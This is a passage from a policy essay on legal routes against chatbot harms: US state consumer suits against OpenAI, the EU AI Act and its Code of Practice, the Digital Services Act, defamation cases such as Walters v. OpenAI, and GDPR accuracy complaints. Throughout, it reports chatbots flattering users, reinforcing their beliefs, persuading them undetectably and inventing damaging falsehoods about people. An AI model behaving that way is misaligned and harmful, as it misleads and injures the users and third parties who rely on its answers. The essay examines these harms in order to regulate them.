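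Florida applies the same approach to hallucination. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes ads that show ChatGPT helping to run a farm, fix cars and manage people's health, and quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state objects that the ads don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong, then lists errors, including bad tax advice and invented court cases that got lawyers fined.

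Some of this evidence is old, including the 2025 European Broadcasting Union and BBC study of news answers. Later improvements in the models don't make earlier advertising accurate, though they may weaken the case for ordering changes now.

OpenAI can reply that a warning below ChatGPT's text box tells users it can make mistakes. A court would have to decide whether that warning corrects the impression the ads give. If it does, OpenAI could keep the warning without reducing the error rate.

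The possible penalty also depends on what counts as a violation. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each one, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. If 50,000 tenants relied on the same wrong deadline, a court that counted each tenant as a violation could impose up to $500 million, while a court that counted only a single misleading ad could impose up to $10,000.

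### Europe's definition of manipulation

The European Union regulates the models as well as what companies say about them. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which come from the models' advanced capabilities, have a significant impact and can spread widely. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

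The code names four risks that every signatory must examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as risks from "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It mentions persuasion, deception and personalized targeting as the means.

"Strategic" and "targeting" both suggest that someone has a goal, and a hallucinated deadline serves none. A sycophantic model distorts beliefs by pushing people toward whatever they already believe, without steering them toward any particular view. Homogenization doesn't fit either, because nobody has chosen the view on which users converge. Unintended persuasion comes closest, since the code also addresses models that become much more persuasive in long conversations when people can't detect the influence.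 A signatory could therefore have good reason to measure how persuasive a model is when told to persuade, even if it never measures the effect of ordinary chats.

The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) criticized the definition as abstract and asked for it to include concrete threats to elections, such as ads and synthetic voice calls that discourage voting, and disinformation campaigns. These examples would make the definition clearer, but they all involve someone who sets out to manipulate voters. The signatories are still working out what to look for. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where their taskforce discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios.

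Besides examining the four named risks, the code's signatories must look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, as ALLAI (2025) explains. The code also lists a tendency to hallucinate among the model features that can give rise to systemic risk. If a company decided that reinforcing delusions in millions of users threatens public health, it would have to assess that risk. But the company makes this judgment first, and it has little incentive to add to its own duties.

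Once a risk is on the list, the code calls for a clear allocation of responsibility, with oversight by senior management where appropriate, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This is close to the American letter's call for named executives.

The AI Act separately bans systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The technique need only have the effect of distorting behavior, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the company wanted that result. The technique itself must still be purposeful, which is hard to show when flattery is a by-product of training.

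The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fully enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. With access to a model, the Commission could run its own sycophancy tests, but it would have to link a bad result to a systemic risk before ordering a change.

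### Chatbots inside platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act may be better suited to slow, unintended effects. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks from the design and functioning of their services. These risks include foreseeable effects, intended or not, on civic debate, elections, media pluralism and mental well-being. This wording covers unintended persuasion and might cover homogenization.

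The act was written for services that carry other people's content, so it applies to chatbots only in some cases. It covers Google's AI Overviews because they are part of a search engine that the Commission has designated as very large. It also covers Grok where it operates on X. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X over Grok after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That investigation concerns images rather than wrong answers. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold for designation, but a chat that involves no search is harder to classify as a search engine.

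### Defamation

If a model invents something damaging about a person, that person can sue the AI company for defamation, since the model itself can't be sued. In the United States, the plaintiff generally has to show that the company communicated a false statement of fact about them to another person, was at fault and caused harm. Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what others post, is a doubtful defense when the company's own model wrote the statement.

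In Walters v. OpenAI, a journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely answered that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him about its limits and he soon found out that the answer was false. It also found that Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual harm. The court did not accept that releasing a tool known to make mistakes is negligent in itself.

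As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. By definition, nobody at the company intends a model-originated falsehood, and usually nobody there knows about it until the victim complains. The activist Robby Starbuck said Meta's chatbot kept linking him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol after he had warned the company. Meta settled in August 2025, so no court decided how much such a warning matters.

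Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a stronger claim of harm than Walters. It sued Google in 2025 because an AI Overview said the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River for deceptive sales, when the attorney general had actually sued other solar companies. Wolf River says customers canceled contracts after reading the false claim. The warning is also less prominent in an AI Overview than in a chat, because the Overview appears without the user asking for it, above ordinary search results, many of which are reliable.

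In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary order against xAI over a false claim by Grok, which had posted on X that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court treated the claim as xAI's own and told the company to stop making it. German law doesn't require proof of fault for this kind of order, so courts can issue one even when the error was honest, but it doesn't compensate the victim.

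Disclaimers can help a company defend a defamation case by showing that users knew not to rely on its product, but the same evidence can make its advertising look misleading in a consumer case. The Georgia court's reasoning protects a company best when readers distrust its chatbot, so that protection should weaken as models improve and people check them less.

### Complaints about inaccurate personal data

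European data-protection law also requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. In 2024 the Vienna privacy group noyb complained under this law that ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's birthday wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block the information but not correct it.

noyb's second complaint, in March 2025, concerned a far worse error. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, that he had murdered two of his children, and mixed the false claim with correct details such as his home town. Holmen wouldn't need to show that anyone had read the answer or shunned him because of it. noyb also argues that a small disclaimer can't excuse a company from the duty of accuracy.

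Web search now reduces such errors, as OpenAI pointed out, but the old association may remain in the model's weights. The law also covers only inaccurate information about people, such as the false statement about Holmen, so it would not apply to a false deadline for every tenant in a city.

### What each route can reach

| Route | What someone has to show | Harms it fits best | What it tends to miss |
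|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer-protection law | A misleading or unfair business practice | Hallucination in a product sold as reliable; sycophancy in one sold as safe | Harms about which the company has made no claims |
| Defamation | A damaging falsehood about an identifiable victim; in the US, also fault | Hallucination about a person or company | Errors about laws, health or history; flattery |
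| EU data-protection law | Inaccurate personal data | Hallucination about a living person | Anything not about a person |
| EU AI Act | A systemic risk, or a banned technique likely to cause significant harm | Strong persuasive abilities; perhaps sycophancy on a large scale | Small effects that no test can tie to a model |
| Digital Services Act | A risk from a very large platform or search engine | Unintended persuasion; perhaps homogenization | Chatbots that are neither |

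The tenant's best hope is consumer law, under which a state attorney general could combine her loss with thousands of others in one case. She could in theory sue for negligence herself, but the lost deposit wouldn't cover a lawyer's fees, and she may never learn why she lost it. So far the states have concentrated on suicides, violence and children, where the harm is most serious and juries are most likely to be sympathetic.

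### Objections to a duty to tell the truth

OpenAI will probably argue, as Meta did, that the First Amendment protects its product's output. American courts are wary of punishing statements just for being false. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, although fraud, defamation and false advertising remain punishable. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case over a boy's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do. The October suits partly avoid the problem by challenging what OpenAI said about ChatGPT. But the states also want courts to order changes in how ChatGPT works, and those orders could raise the question again.

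A second objection is that officials would use such a duty against answers they dislike. This has already happened on a small scale. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, accused four AI companies of possible deceptive practices after chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The ranking was an opinion, and Bailey used the same kind of law that could help the tenant.

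Heavy penalties could also make assistants useless. If a company earned one cent for a right answer and paid $1,000 for a wrong one, it would lose money on average by answering unless the answer was more than about 99.999% likely to be right. The assistant would tell the tenant to consult a lawyer, which she may not be able to afford, and she might then guess the deadline herself.

Companies also object to facing different rules in every state, and OpenAI says it wants policies for the whole industry. The law firm Fox Rothschild noted that the attorneys general's letter coincided with an executive order from Trump seeking a single national standard. The attorneys general answer that people are being hurt now. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said Congress had more than 150 AI bills before it, most of which had not received even a committee vote.

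These objections are strongest against a rule that makes a company liable for every false answer. The duty that Wachter and colleagues propose for careless speech partly addresses them, because it concerns the care a provider takes. A court could ask whether the company tested for a known fault, warned people honestly and corrected errors that users reported, without ruling on each answer. The court would still need a standard for how much sycophancy a careful company may leave in its model, and neither the attorneys general nor the European code has set one.
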